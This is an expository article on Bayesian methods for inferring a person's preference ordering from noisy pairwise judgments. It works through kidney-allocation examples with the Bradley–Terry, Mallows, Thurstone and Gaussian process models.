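# Bayesian Learning of a Person's Preference Ordering from Their Judgments

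## What it means to learn a person's ordering from their answers

Bayesian preference learning is a statistical method for inferring a person's ranking of options from a limited number of answers, any of which may be mistaken. The learner starts with a probability for each ranking the person might hold and revises those probabilities after every answer. The method matters for AI systems that act on someone's behalf, because developers cannot ask that person in advance about every choice the system will face.

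Suppose a hospital has one kidney and three patients who need it. Patient A is 30, hardly drinks, and has skin cancer in remission. Patient B is 30, had five alcoholic drinks a day before falling ill, and has no other major health problem. Patient C is 70, hardly drinks, and is otherwise healthy. A researcher asks one person to choose between them two at a time, and the person picks A over B and then B over C. The researcher can infer that this person would also pick A over C if the person has a ranking of the three patients and the two answers reflect it accurately enough.

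Researchers have collected answers like these on matters ranging from food donation to medical resources (Flanigan and Si, 2026, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*). Three moral settings have become common test cases. Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online platform, decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash; *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) drew on 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. In studies of kidney allocation, participants choose which of two patients should receive an organ. In the life jacket dilemma, an aircraft is about to crash and respondents rank the passengers who might get its only life jacket. Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022) put this dilemma to 673 people for *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*.

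### Orderings, ties and utility

A ≽ B means that the person regards A as at least as good a choice as B. The relation is complete if, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. A relation with both properties is a preference ordering, and it contains no cycles of strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* calls an ordering that permits ties a "weak ordering". In a tie, A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold and the person is indifferent. Three patients can be ordered in six ways without ties and thirteen ways if ties are allowed.

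If the person must pick a winner in each of the three pairs, transitivity rules out two of the eight possible sets of answers. Those two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The other six each match an ordering. It is fairly easy to produce a cycle with these three patients because each pair differs on two features. Someone who compares A with B on drinking, B with C on age, and C with A on cancer will produce one, even though they have a reasonable basis for each choice.

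Completeness is also a demanding assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. More thought will settle some comparisons like this, but others have several equally good resolutions, and some have none.

A utility function assigns a number u to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Every weak ordering of a finite list, such as a list of three patients, has one. A cycle has none because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition to test whether language models' moral choices fit any ranking. With infinitely many options, even a weak ordering can lack a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's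 *Notes to Preferences* cite Debreu's result that this can happen when a person gives one good absolute priority over another, so that no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first.

Utility numbers can express more than an ordering does. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C represent the same ordering as 100, 2 and 1, and the ordering favours neither set. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto made a related point against the economists of his day, arguing that they should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less because they had no accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. Anyone who takes 100 and 2 to mean that A matters fifty times as much as B has added an assumption, which needs evidence beyond the ranking.

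### Answers as evidence

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) recounts a transplant surgeon's story of being woken at 3 a.m. to decide which of his patients would get a kidney from a car-crash victim. He had only a few minutes, no time to look at charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. His answer was evidence about his values, but any of these factors could have distorted it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want AI to predict the judgment he would make if he were informed, unconfused and impartial.

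That story involves two kinds of error. A groggy surgeon may slip at random, and slips are more likely when two options are nearly equal in utility. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its study of heart transplants. Asking more questions will average out these slips. Favouritism, however, pushes every answer the same way, so asking more questions of the same type will not reveal it. A learner that sees only the answers will treat the bias as part of the ordering.

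The form of the question also affects what an answer can reveal. An elicited judgment is an answer to a question designed to bring out a preference, and it usually takes one of four forms.

| Form | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "A or B?" | The direction of one preference | Its strength, and whether the person was torn or indifferent |
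| Ranking of several options | "Put A, B and C in order" | Every pair at once: three pairs from three options, six from four | Whether separate pairwise questions would have produced a cycle |
| Rating | "Score each patient from 0 to 5" | An order and a rough spacing | The order of options with the same score |
| Stated importance of features | "How much should age count?" | A reason that carries over to new patients | Whether the person follows it in actual choices |

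The life jacket survey combined several of these. Each participant faced twelve scenarios with two passengers, four with three and one with four, so seventeen questions gave thirty pairwise preferences. Mohsin and colleagues then asked how important each feature had been and invited a short written explanation. The Moral Machine's data contain only pairwise choices, about fourteen per respondent on average, so the dataset is very large but has little information about any one person.

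Pairwise comparisons are easy to answer, but a forced choice records the same kind of answer from someone who is conflicted and someone who is indifferent. Flanigan and Si illustrate this by contrasting a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers with a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The question format can also affect which preferences people express. The Moral Machine's results seem to show that people want cars to value some lives above others, but Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute that pattern to its trolley-style questions.

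### Bayes' rule

Let R stand for one possible ordering and a for an answer the person gives. Bayes' rule is

$$P(R \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(a \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

The term P(R) is the prior, the probability of the ordering R before the answer comes in. The response model gives P(a | R), the probability of answer a if R is the person's true ordering. The posterior, P(R | a), is the probability of R after the answer comes in. It equals the prior times P(a | R), divided by the sum of that product over all the candidate orderings. Dividing by this sum makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

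Three items A, B and C have six possible orderings without ties. When the person picks A over B, the three orderings with A above B gain probability and the other three lose it. Those other three keep some probability if the response model allows for mistakes, so a later answer can raise it again. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next question. The same rule works when the unknown is a set of hidden utilities, with an integral over utilities replacing the sum over orderings.

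Bayes' rule is a theorem, so disputes about the method are about its inputs. If people contradict their own ordering more often than the response model assumes, the posterior will settle too quickly on one ordering. If they have no stable ordering, every candidate is wrong, but the posterior probabilities will still sum to one.

### When the ordering is enough

A system that must give one kidney to A, B or C needs to know only which of them the person ranks first. Any set of numbers that preserves the person's ordering leads to the same decision, so errors in the numbers don't affect the decision unless they reverse the order of at least two patients.

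In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) studied kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers wanted to break those ties according to public moral judgment.

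The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions for and 10 against, health-related behaviour 53 for and 5 against, and general health 44 for and 9 against. The instructions had used age as an example, which the researchers acknowledge probably inflated its count. They then gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Combining these values produced eight patient profiles, including A, B and C above. Another 289 people each judged all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 comparisons. They chose A in 76.8% of the comparisons it appeared in, B in 63.2% and C in 56.1%.

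To turn the choices into weights the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a response model in which the chance of choosing profile i over profile j is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

where p is a profile's score. With the favourite profile (30, light drinker, healthy) fixed at 1, A scored 0.236, B 0.103 and C 0.070. On those scores a randomly chosen respondent would prefer A to B about 70% of the time and B to C about 60%. The scores therefore measure how reliably people choose one patient over another. They do not show that saving the favourite is four times as important as saving A, as Freedman and colleagues themselves warn.

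The team then ran twenty simulations of five years of daily matching, using the scores only to choose among solutions with the maximum number of transplants. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but the scores considerably changed which pairs did. With the scores, patients with the favourite profile received matches nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with a history of cancer. Almost all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

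Next they replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 for the favourite down to 0.993 for the last. The matches barely changed, and the same was true with other weights that kept the order. Changing the weights can still change which patients are saved. Under the original scores, saving the best-ranked and worst-ranked patients has a higher total (1.003) than saving the second and third (0.339), but under the even weights it has a lower one (1.993 against 1.997). Such cases evidently had little influence in the simulated pool.

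The finding applies to breaking ties when the number of transplants is fixed. Freedman and colleagues declined to use their weights to decide whether two patients of one kind should outrank three of another, because no respondent had compared groups of different sizes. They also presented the study as a proof of concept, with online workers standing in for doctors, patients and policy-makers.

Relative weights do matter in heart allocation. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the overall results of an allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity, instead of comparing individual patients. A policy can trade a little of one result for a little of another, so the ratios between the weights determine which policy is best. Measured by the weights they elicited, current US policy achieves 66% of what the best policy could have achieved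 with hindsight, and a policy they optimized for those weights achieves 95%. The weights encode an ordering over a much larger set of options, every possible mix of outcomes, and this is enough to fix the ratios between the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number still leaves this ordering unchanged.

The 2020 study also pooled 289 people into a single set of scores, a limitation that bears more directly on learning about one person. Some respondents preferred other patients to the overall favourite, and the algorithm did not account for their disagreement. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same answers to fit a distribution over preference functions, in which the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person around a group average. Each time a patient and donor entered the simulated exchange,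 the algorithm drew one function at random from this distribution and used it to weight that donor's possible donations.

Freedman scored the results by each recipient's rank, from 1 to 8, in the ordering drawn for the donor. Over fifty runs, the median of the average rank was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method because Freedman used the same functions to choose its matches and to score them. Freedman fitted the distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that made the survey answers most probable. The function drawn for a donor is a random sample from the population and does not depend on the donor's own beliefs. A Bayesian learner could use the same distribution as a prior for a new person and revise it as that person answers.

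## Updating beliefs about an ordering one answer at a time

The three kidney patients can be ordered in six ways: ABC (A first, C last), ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. In the simplest version of the method, the learner knows nothing about the person and gives each ordering a prior probability of 1/6. The response model here is the constant-error model, in which each answer has a 0.1 probability of contradicting the person's true ordering, whichever pair the question is about, and errors on different questions are independent.

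The person picks A over B. Under the three orderings with A above B, this answer had probability 0.9, and under the other three it had probability 0.1. Bayes' rule raises the first three to 0.30 each and lowers the others to 0.033 each. Then the person picks B over C. ABC agrees with both answers, so its weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Four orderings agree with one answer and get 0.09 each. CBA agrees with neither and gets 0.01. The weights add up to 1.18, so the posterior probability of ABC is 0.81/1.18, or about 0.69.

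The learner can now estimate how the person ranks A and C, even though nobody has asked them to compare the two. A ranks above C in ABC, ACB and BAC, whose weights add up to 0.99, so the probability that the person ranks A above C is 0.99/1.18, or about 0.84. The probability that the person would *answer* "A over C" is lower, about 0.77, because their answer could differ from their ranking.

| Ordering | Prior | After "A over B" | After "B over C" | After "C over A" | After "A over B" again |
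|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.686 | 0.300 | 0.445 |
| ACB | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| BAC | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| BCA | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.300 | 0.049 |
| CAB | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.076 | 0.300 | 0.445 |
| CBA | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.005 |

### A cycle in the answers

The fifth column shows the result if the person then picks C over A. No ordering agrees with all three answers. ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict one answer and tie at 0.30, while the other three orderings each contradict two. Each patient now has a one in three chance of ranking first, so a hospital with one kidney has learned nothing about which patient this person would choose. The learner still has a little information about the pairs, since it gives each of the three answers a probability of 0.63 of matching the person's ordering.

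Asking about A and B again helps. If the person repeats "A over B", ABC and CAB tie at about 0.45. The learner is now 94% confident that A ranks above B, but it is at exactly 50% on the other two pairs, because "B over C" and "C over A" are equally likely to be the mistake. The probability of ranking first for the kidney is 0.49 for A, 0.45 for C and only 0.05 for B. This calculation treats the repeated answer as new evidence, even if the person only remembers the earlier answer and sticks to it, in which case the repeated answer adds no information.

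The whole table follows from one rule. If k(R) is the number of answers that ordering R contradicts, and ε is the error rate, then

$$P(R \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(R)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k(R)}$$

With ε = 0.1, each contradiction divides an ordering's weight by nine relative to an ordering without it. The sequence in which the answers arrive does not affect the final weights. If all orderings have the same prior, the most probable one is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. Braverman and Mossel (2007) use this fact in *Noisy sorting without resampling* to study long lists with only one recorded answer per pair. They prove that the exact order of a long list cannot be recovered under this kind of noise, but that the most likely ordering is close to the true one. With high probability, no item is out of place by more than a constant multiple of the logarithm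 of the list's length.

None of the candidate orderings contains a cycle, so the method attributes every cycle in the person's answers to error and can never conclude that their preferences really are cyclic. Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024) concede in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* that assuming a true ranking behind the answers is a mathematical idealization.

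### How much the error rate and the prior matter

The figure of 0.69 depends heavily on the assumed error rate. The next table starts from equal priors each time.

| Error rate | ABC after two answers | A above C after two answers | Each leading ordering after the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
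| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A learner that assumes an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 20% will therefore be far too confident after two answers. If it assumes 50%, it treats each answer as a coin flip and never updates its prior. If it assumes exactly zero, each answer rules out half of the six orderings and a cycle of answers rules out all of them, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

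The prior matters most when the answers conflict. If CAB has a prior of 0.5 and the other five orderings have 0.1 each, ABC still leads after "A over B" and "B over C", with 0.53 against 0.29 for CAB. After "C over A" completes the cycle, CAB has 0.68, while ABC and BCA have 0.14 each. The answers fit all three equally well, so CAB keeps its original five-to-one advantage over each of the other two. At this error rate, a five-to-one prior shifts the odds a little less than one answer does, and a few consistent answers will overturn it.

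### Learning the error rate

The learner can also treat the error rate as unknown, give it a prior, and learn about it from cycles. If a person with error rate ε answers all three pairs once, the chance of a cycle is ε(1 − ε), which is 9% at ε = 0.1 and 21% at ε = 0.3. Suppose the learner initially considers these two rates equally likely. One cycle raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.50 to 0.70, while a consistent set of answers lowers it only to 0.46. After the cycle, the learner averages over both rates and gives ABC, BCA and CAB probability 0.25 each, instead of the 0.30 they would get if the error rate were known to be 0.1. The chance of a cycle is never more than 25%, so no error rate can account for someone whose answers to such triples form cycles more often than that.

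Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, did this with real answers. They played twelve electronic sounds to 46 listeners and asked which sound in each pair more strongly evoked human physical movement. Each listener heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs. Of the 46 listeners, 37 contradicted themselves, and a method without an error term would have failed for them.

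The prior for the error rate is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions. Its two parameters work like counts of contradictions and agreements. Given a candidate ordering, the learner updates the prior by adding the actual counts. A flat prior starts both counts at one, so if an ordering contradicts 3 of 30 answers, the counts become 4 and 28, and the average estimate of the error rate is 4/32, or 12.5%. Because the ordering is also unknown, the algorithm alternates between drawing orderings given the current rate and drawing a rate given the current orderings.

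Crispino and colleagues cut the distribution off at 0.5. Without that limit, the data could not distinguish a person who follows ABC and errs 10% of the time from one who follows CBA and errs 90% of the time. They also used a single rate for all 46 listeners, which pools 1,380 answers but treats careful and careless listeners alike. They suggest that people discover their ranking as they go and find it harder to remember earlier comparisons as the session continues. If so, error rates should change during the session, which fits the constant-error model rather poorly.

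### The Mallows model

A flat prior treats ABC and its reverse as equally plausible even when the learner has a good initial guess. The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, spreads probability around a central ranking. The further a ranking is from the centre, the lower its probability:

$$P(r \mid \rho, \alpha) = \frac{1}{Z_n(\alpha)}\exp\left\{-\frac{\alpha}{n}\,d(r,\rho)\right\}$$

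Here ρ is the central ranking, n is the number of options and d is a distance between rankings. The parameter α controls how tightly the rankings cluster around ρ, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. At α = 0 every ranking is equally likely.

A common choice for d is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. ABC and CAB put A and B in the same order but reverse the other two pairs, so their distance is 2. The distance from ABC to CBA is 3, the maximum for three options. With ABC at the centre, and α set so that each pair in the opposite order halves the probability, ABC has probability 0.38, ACB and BAC have 0.19 each, BCA and CAB have 0.10 each, and CBA has 0.05. With this prior, the answers "A over B" and "B over C" raise the probability of ABC to 0.86, compared with 0.69 with a uniform prior.

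The Mallows model is closely related to the constant-error model. If a person answers every pair once and the answers contain no cycles, they form a ranking. Given that there are no cycles, the ranking's probability is multiplied by ε/(1 − ε) for each pair it orders differently from the true ordering, so it follows a Mallows distribution with Kendall distance. Braverman (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, analyses both models, calling them noisy comparisons and noisy orders, and shows that in both cases the most likely ordering is probably close to the true one.

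*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) presents a Bayesian version of the model for groups of people. Each person's ranking is drawn from a distribution centred on a consensus ranking. The learner infers the consensus, the spread and the individual rankings together. A Mallows prior on the consensus has the same effect as adding one imaginary respondent who ranks the options in the order the researcher expects. Vitelli and colleagues used a flat prior in their analyses. *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) instead develops priors based on an expert's judgment, a literature review or earlier data.

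Vitelli and colleagues also accept pairwise answers, but only if these are mutually compatible. Their algorithm first adds the preferences implied by transitivity, then considers only orderings that respect the full set. This assumes an error rate of zero, so the method fails as soon as a person's answers contain a cycle. Crispino and colleagues fixed this by adding an error rate. Their model therefore has two kinds of noise, with α describing how far people's orderings differ from the consensus and ε describing how often people's answers contradict their own orderings.

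Crispino and colleagues tested how well this method recovers individual orderings by simulating 40 people, each with a true ranking of ten items, who compared about 25 of the 45 possible pairs. The model's top three items were all in the person's true top five for 92.5% of people when the error rate was 5%, and for 72.5% when it was 20%. Two simulations with the same settings and a 10% error rate gave 87.5% and 97.5%, so small differences between these figures mean little. Real people also may not make errors in exactly the way the model assumes, as the simulated people did.

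### Sampling when there are too many orderings to list

Ten options have 3,628,800 orderings, few enough for a computer to score them all for a single person. This becomes impractical with fifteen options, which have about 1.3 trillion orderings, and harder in a group model, which has to infer an ordering for each member. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids scoring every ordering by taking a random walk through them. The walk is designed so that, in the long run, the time it spends at each ordering is proportional to that ordering's posterior probability.

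The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is the usual way to construct such a walk. In the earlier example, after the person has said "A over B" and "B over C", the walk might start at ABC, which has weight 0.81. The algorithm proposes a small random change, such as swapping B and C to get ACB, which has weight 0.09. It accepts a move to a lower weight with probability equal to the ratio of the two weights, here 1/9, and otherwise stays where it is for another step. It always accepts a move to a higher weight, such as the move from ACB back to ABC. If these two moves are equally likely to be proposed, the walk, in the long run, spends nine times as long at ABC as at ACB, which matches the table. The algorithm uses only ratios of weights, so it works without the total of 1.18. The estimated probability that A ranks above C is the share of steps at which the current ordering has A above C.

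To propose a new ordering, Vitelli and colleagues move one item a few places up or down and shift the items in between, whereas Crispino and colleagues swap two items. Crispino and colleagues give the example of a person who has given seven answers about five items, where three of the answers form a cycle. The current ordering contradicts one answer. Some swaps leave that count unchanged, so only the consensus affects whether the algorithm accepts them. If the new ordering would contradict a second answer, the algorithm also applies the penalty of ε/(1 − ε).

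Another total, Z, is harder to avoid when the spread α is unknown, because the algorithm has to compare different values of α and Z changes with them. Z has an exact formula for Kendall distance. For some other distances, Vitelli and colleagues approximate Z in advance over a range of values of α, and in their simulations the approximation made no visible difference to the inferred consensus. *BayesMallows* (2019) describes a software package that includes these methods and also handles cyclic answers.

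Random walks can also get stuck. After the fourth answer in the example, ABC and CAB each have a probability of 0.445, but no single swap turns one into the other. The walk has to pass through an ordering with a probability of 0.05 or less, and most proposed moves to such an ordering are rejected. With more options, the most probable orderings can be much further apart. *Pseudo-Mallows for Efficient Probabilistic Preference Learning* (2022) reports that the algorithm of Vitelli and colleagues converges slowly for this reason and proposes a faster approximation. For the sound experiment, Crispino and colleagues ran a million steps after discarding the first 200,000.

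Very small datasets are also difficult. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), a study of how diseases progress, tried the Bayesian Mallows method on sets of two to four partial rankings. Repeated runs on the same data produced central rankings that barely agreed, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A Bradley–Terry fit scored above 0.9. These experiments were preliminary, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. A likely explanation for the disagreement is that so little data leaves many orderings with similar probabilities. In that case, any single "best" ordering is close to arbitrary, and the learner should report the probabilities instead.

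With six orderings, updating after each answer is easy because the learner only multiplies six numbers. An MCMC algorithm has to start again whenever new data arrive. Sørensen and colleagues replace it with a large set of weighted guesses, which their algorithm reweights and refreshes as data come in. It updates when a new person joins, and each person joins only once, so it does not yet update after each answer from the same person. The most recent extension, *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026), removes a different limitation, which is that researchers had to choose the number of groups in advance. It lets people fall into groups with different central rankings and infers the number of groups along with everything else.

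### Close calls

The main objection to the constant-error model is that people make more mistakes when they like two options almost equally. A learner that assumes the same error rate for every pair gives too little weight to answers about easy pairs and too much to answers about hard ones.

Crispino and colleagues offer a second response model in which the error rate depends on how far apart the two options are in the person's ranking. If g is the difference in rank, the log-odds of a mistake are

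$$\log\frac{P(\text{mistake})}{1-P(\text{mistake})} = -\beta_0 - \beta_1\,\frac{g-1}{n-2}$$

Both β parameters are positive. The first keeps the error rate for neighbours below one half, and the second lowers the rate as the gap grows. With three patients and both parameters set to log 4 (about 1.39), the error rate is 20% for neighbours and about 6% when comparing the first with the last.

With these values, the answers "A over B" and "B over C" give the ordering ABC a posterior probability of 0.56 and give A ranking above C a probability of 0.88. With a constant error rate of 15%, roughly the average over the three pairs, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.78. Compared with the constant rate, the varying rates leave the learner about as sure of the full ordering but surer that A ranks above C.

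The cycle changes more, because all six orderings return to 1/6 after "C over A". ABC contradicts only one answer, but that answer compares its first and last patients, and a mistake about those two is unlikely. ACB contradicts two answers, both about neighbours, and with these values two small mistakes are exactly as probable as one large one. The constant-error model made ABC nine times as probable as ACB on the same evidence. Resolving a cycle by choosing the ordering with the fewest contradictions therefore assumes that all mistakes are equally likely.

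The distance in a Mallows model involves the same choice. Sørensen and colleagues recount that Mallows started from the probability that a person ranks a pair in the same order as the central ranking. This gives the Kendall distance if the probability is the same for all pairs, and the Spearman distance, which adds up the squared differences in rank, if it rises with the pair's gap in rank. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) estimates the distance from the data, but it uses maximum likelihood and so gives no posterior.

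There is little evidence yet that modeling errors as distance-dependent improves what the learner infers. When Crispino and colleagues fitted their second model to answers simulated from it, they estimated β₁ to be close to zero, which makes the model nearly the same as the constant-error model. Either the simulated effect was weak or the answers contained too little information to detect it. They used the constant error rate for the real listeners.

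Rank is also a crude measure of how close two options are in preference. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, the fitted scores imply that a random respondent picks the favourite profile over A about 81% of the time, and A over B about 70% of the time, although both pairs are adjacent in the ranking. Those percentages reflect both slips and real disagreement between respondents, but the gaps between options in one person's ranking can be just as uneven. A model that uses only ranks has to give both pairs the same error rate, whereas one with a score for each option, such as Bradley–Terry, can give them different rates.

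## Inferring hidden scores instead of whole orderings

Systems that learn from comparisons usually infer a utility for each option and then sort the options by utility. This allows for close calls and leaves far fewer unknowns, since ten options have only ten utilities but millions of possible orderings. Utilities can also depend on features such as a patient's age, so the learner can rank patients it has never asked about.

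*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes the main alternative, a function that takes two options and predicts which one the person will choose. Unlike utilities, such a function can represent cyclic preferences. But it has to learn from the person's answers that preferences are usually transitive, which takes more answers than one person is likely to give.

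### Utility plus noise

Suppose a person has a fixed utility u for each option, but at the moment of choice acts on that utility plus a random error e. They pick A over B if u(A) + e(A) is greater than u(B) + e(B), or equivalently if e(B) − e(A) is less than u(A) − u(B). The response model therefore depends only on the distribution of the difference between the two errors.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the noise is normal. If each error has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2σ. This gives the Thurstone model:

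$$P(A > B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the utilities are equal. With σ = 1, a person picks the better of two options 76% of the time when their utilities differ by one unit.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different noise distribution, the Gumbel, which is a lopsided bell curve. An error drawn from it is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If A's noisy utility is t, then B's is lower with probability exp(−e^(u(B)−t)). Averaging over every value t could take gives

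$$P(A > B) = \int e^{u(A)-t}\, e^{-e^{u(A)-t}}\, e^{-e^{u(B)-t}}\,dt = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

This is the formula from the kidney survey, with each score p equal to e^u. The survey's scores correspond to utilities of 0 for the favourite profile, −1.44 for A, −2.27 for B and −2.66 for C.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are hard to tell apart when two options are close, but they differ more when one option is much better. If the curves are scaled to match near the middle, then at a gap of five logistic units the probability of a mistake is about 0.7% under Bradley–Terry and about 0.2% under Thurstone. One careless answer to an easy question will therefore change the estimates more under the Thurstone model, which assumes normal noise.

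### Utilities that depend on features

The simplest way to use features is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results:

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d, \qquad P(x > y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k(x_k-y_k)}}$$

The learner now infers the weights. Only features that differ between the two options affect the answer. In the kidney survey, three weights could replace the eight separate scores. If the utilities above belonged to one person, the weights would be 2.66 for being 30 instead of 70, 2.27 for light drinking, and 1.44 for having no history of cancer.

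These weights also rank patients other than A, B and C. For example, a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer scores 2.66 and a 70-year-old light drinker who has had cancer scores 2.27, so the model predicts that the person picks the younger patient 60% of the time. The figure is the same for B over C, who differ in the same two ways but have no history of cancer, because the model assumes that the effects of features add up. This assumption fails for someone who thinks heavy drinking matters more in a patient who has had cancer, and the model would need another weight for that combination. The model also gives a 50-year-old a score halfway between those of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, although nobody asked about that age.

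To see how the learner updates a weight, suppose there is one feature, such as decades of expected survival after a transplant, and its weight is −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal prior probability. The person picks the patient who is one unit ahead on that feature.

| Weight | Prior | Chance of this answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
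| 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The probability that the weight is positive rises from 0.50 to 0.68. A positive weight means the person ranks patients from longest to shortest expected survival, so 0.68 is also the probability of that whole ordering, however many patients there are. The probability of the reverse ordering is 0.11, and the remaining 0.21 is the probability that the person doesn't care about survival.

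If the person then answers a similar question the other way, the posterior becomes 0.26, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.14. The probability of a positive weight drops to 0.40, below its starting value, because someone with a weight of 2 would rarely give conflicting answers.

With no restriction on the weight, the maximum likelihood estimate after the first answer is infinite, because the probability of that answer, 1/(1 + e^(−w)), keeps rising as w grows. From this single answer, the fitted model predicts with certainty that the person will always choose longer survival. Ten answers in the same direction give the same result. The estimate is finite only if some answers conflict. For example, if nine out of ten answers favour the patient one unit ahead, the weight is log 9, or about 2.2.

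A prior removes the problem. With a normal prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable weight after one answer is 0.40. Regularised logistic regression, a simpler rival method, finds this weight by the same calculation. A Bayesian learner also keeps the rest of the posterior, which shows how far the weight could plausibly be from its most probable value.

### Gaussian process preference learning

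A linear utility requires ten years of age to count equally at every age. Someone might instead care a lot about the difference between 20 and 40 but little about the difference between 60 and 80. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid choosing a shape in advance by putting a prior on the utility function itself. Their prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the utilities of any finite list of options have a joint normal distribution. The mean is zero and the covariance between two options depends on how similar they are, for example through

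$$K(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_k (x_k-x'_k)^2\right)$$

Suppose age is the only feature and κ is 0.01. The utilities of two patients five years apart in age then have a covariance of 0.88, which falls to 0.14 at twenty years and almost zero at forty. Functions drawn from this prior are smooth because patients of nearly the same age must have nearly the same utility.

Now the person picks a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, and the response model is Thurstone's with σ = 1. The expected utility of a 30-year-old rises from 0 to 0.40, and that of a 70-year-old falls to −0.40. The answer also changes the estimates for ages the learner did not ask about, to 0.35 for a 35-year-old and −0.35 for a 65-year-old. The estimate for a 50-year-old stays at zero because a 50-year-old is equally similar to both patients. The learner now gives a probability of 0.75 that the person ranks 30 above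 70, and 0.72 that they rank 35 above 65.

These predictions depend heavily on κ. With κ = 0.25, patients five years apart have a covariance of only 0.04, and the answer would reveal almost nothing about a 35-year-old. Chu and Ghahramani choose the κ and σ that make the observed answers most probable, averaged over all utility functions. A fully Bayesian method would give κ and σ a prior too, but they thought this might require too much computation. Fixing κ and σ this way is riskier for a single person, because a few answers are weak evidence about how smooth that person's utility is.

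Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with an imaginary person, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. Her utility has three peaks because she likes different temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing, so no linear utility would fit. After 19 comparisons, none of which included 18 °C, it was unclear from the model whether she preferred 20 °C or 18 °C. After 40, the model showed that she almost certainly preferred 20 °C, although she had still not compared the two directly. The example favours the method because Alice never makes a mistake.

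For a pair r and s that the learner has not asked about, Chu and Ghahramani predict the answer with

$$P(r > s \mid \text{answers}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_r-\mu_s}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\Sigma_{rr}+\Sigma_{ss}-2\Sigma_{rs}}}\right)$$

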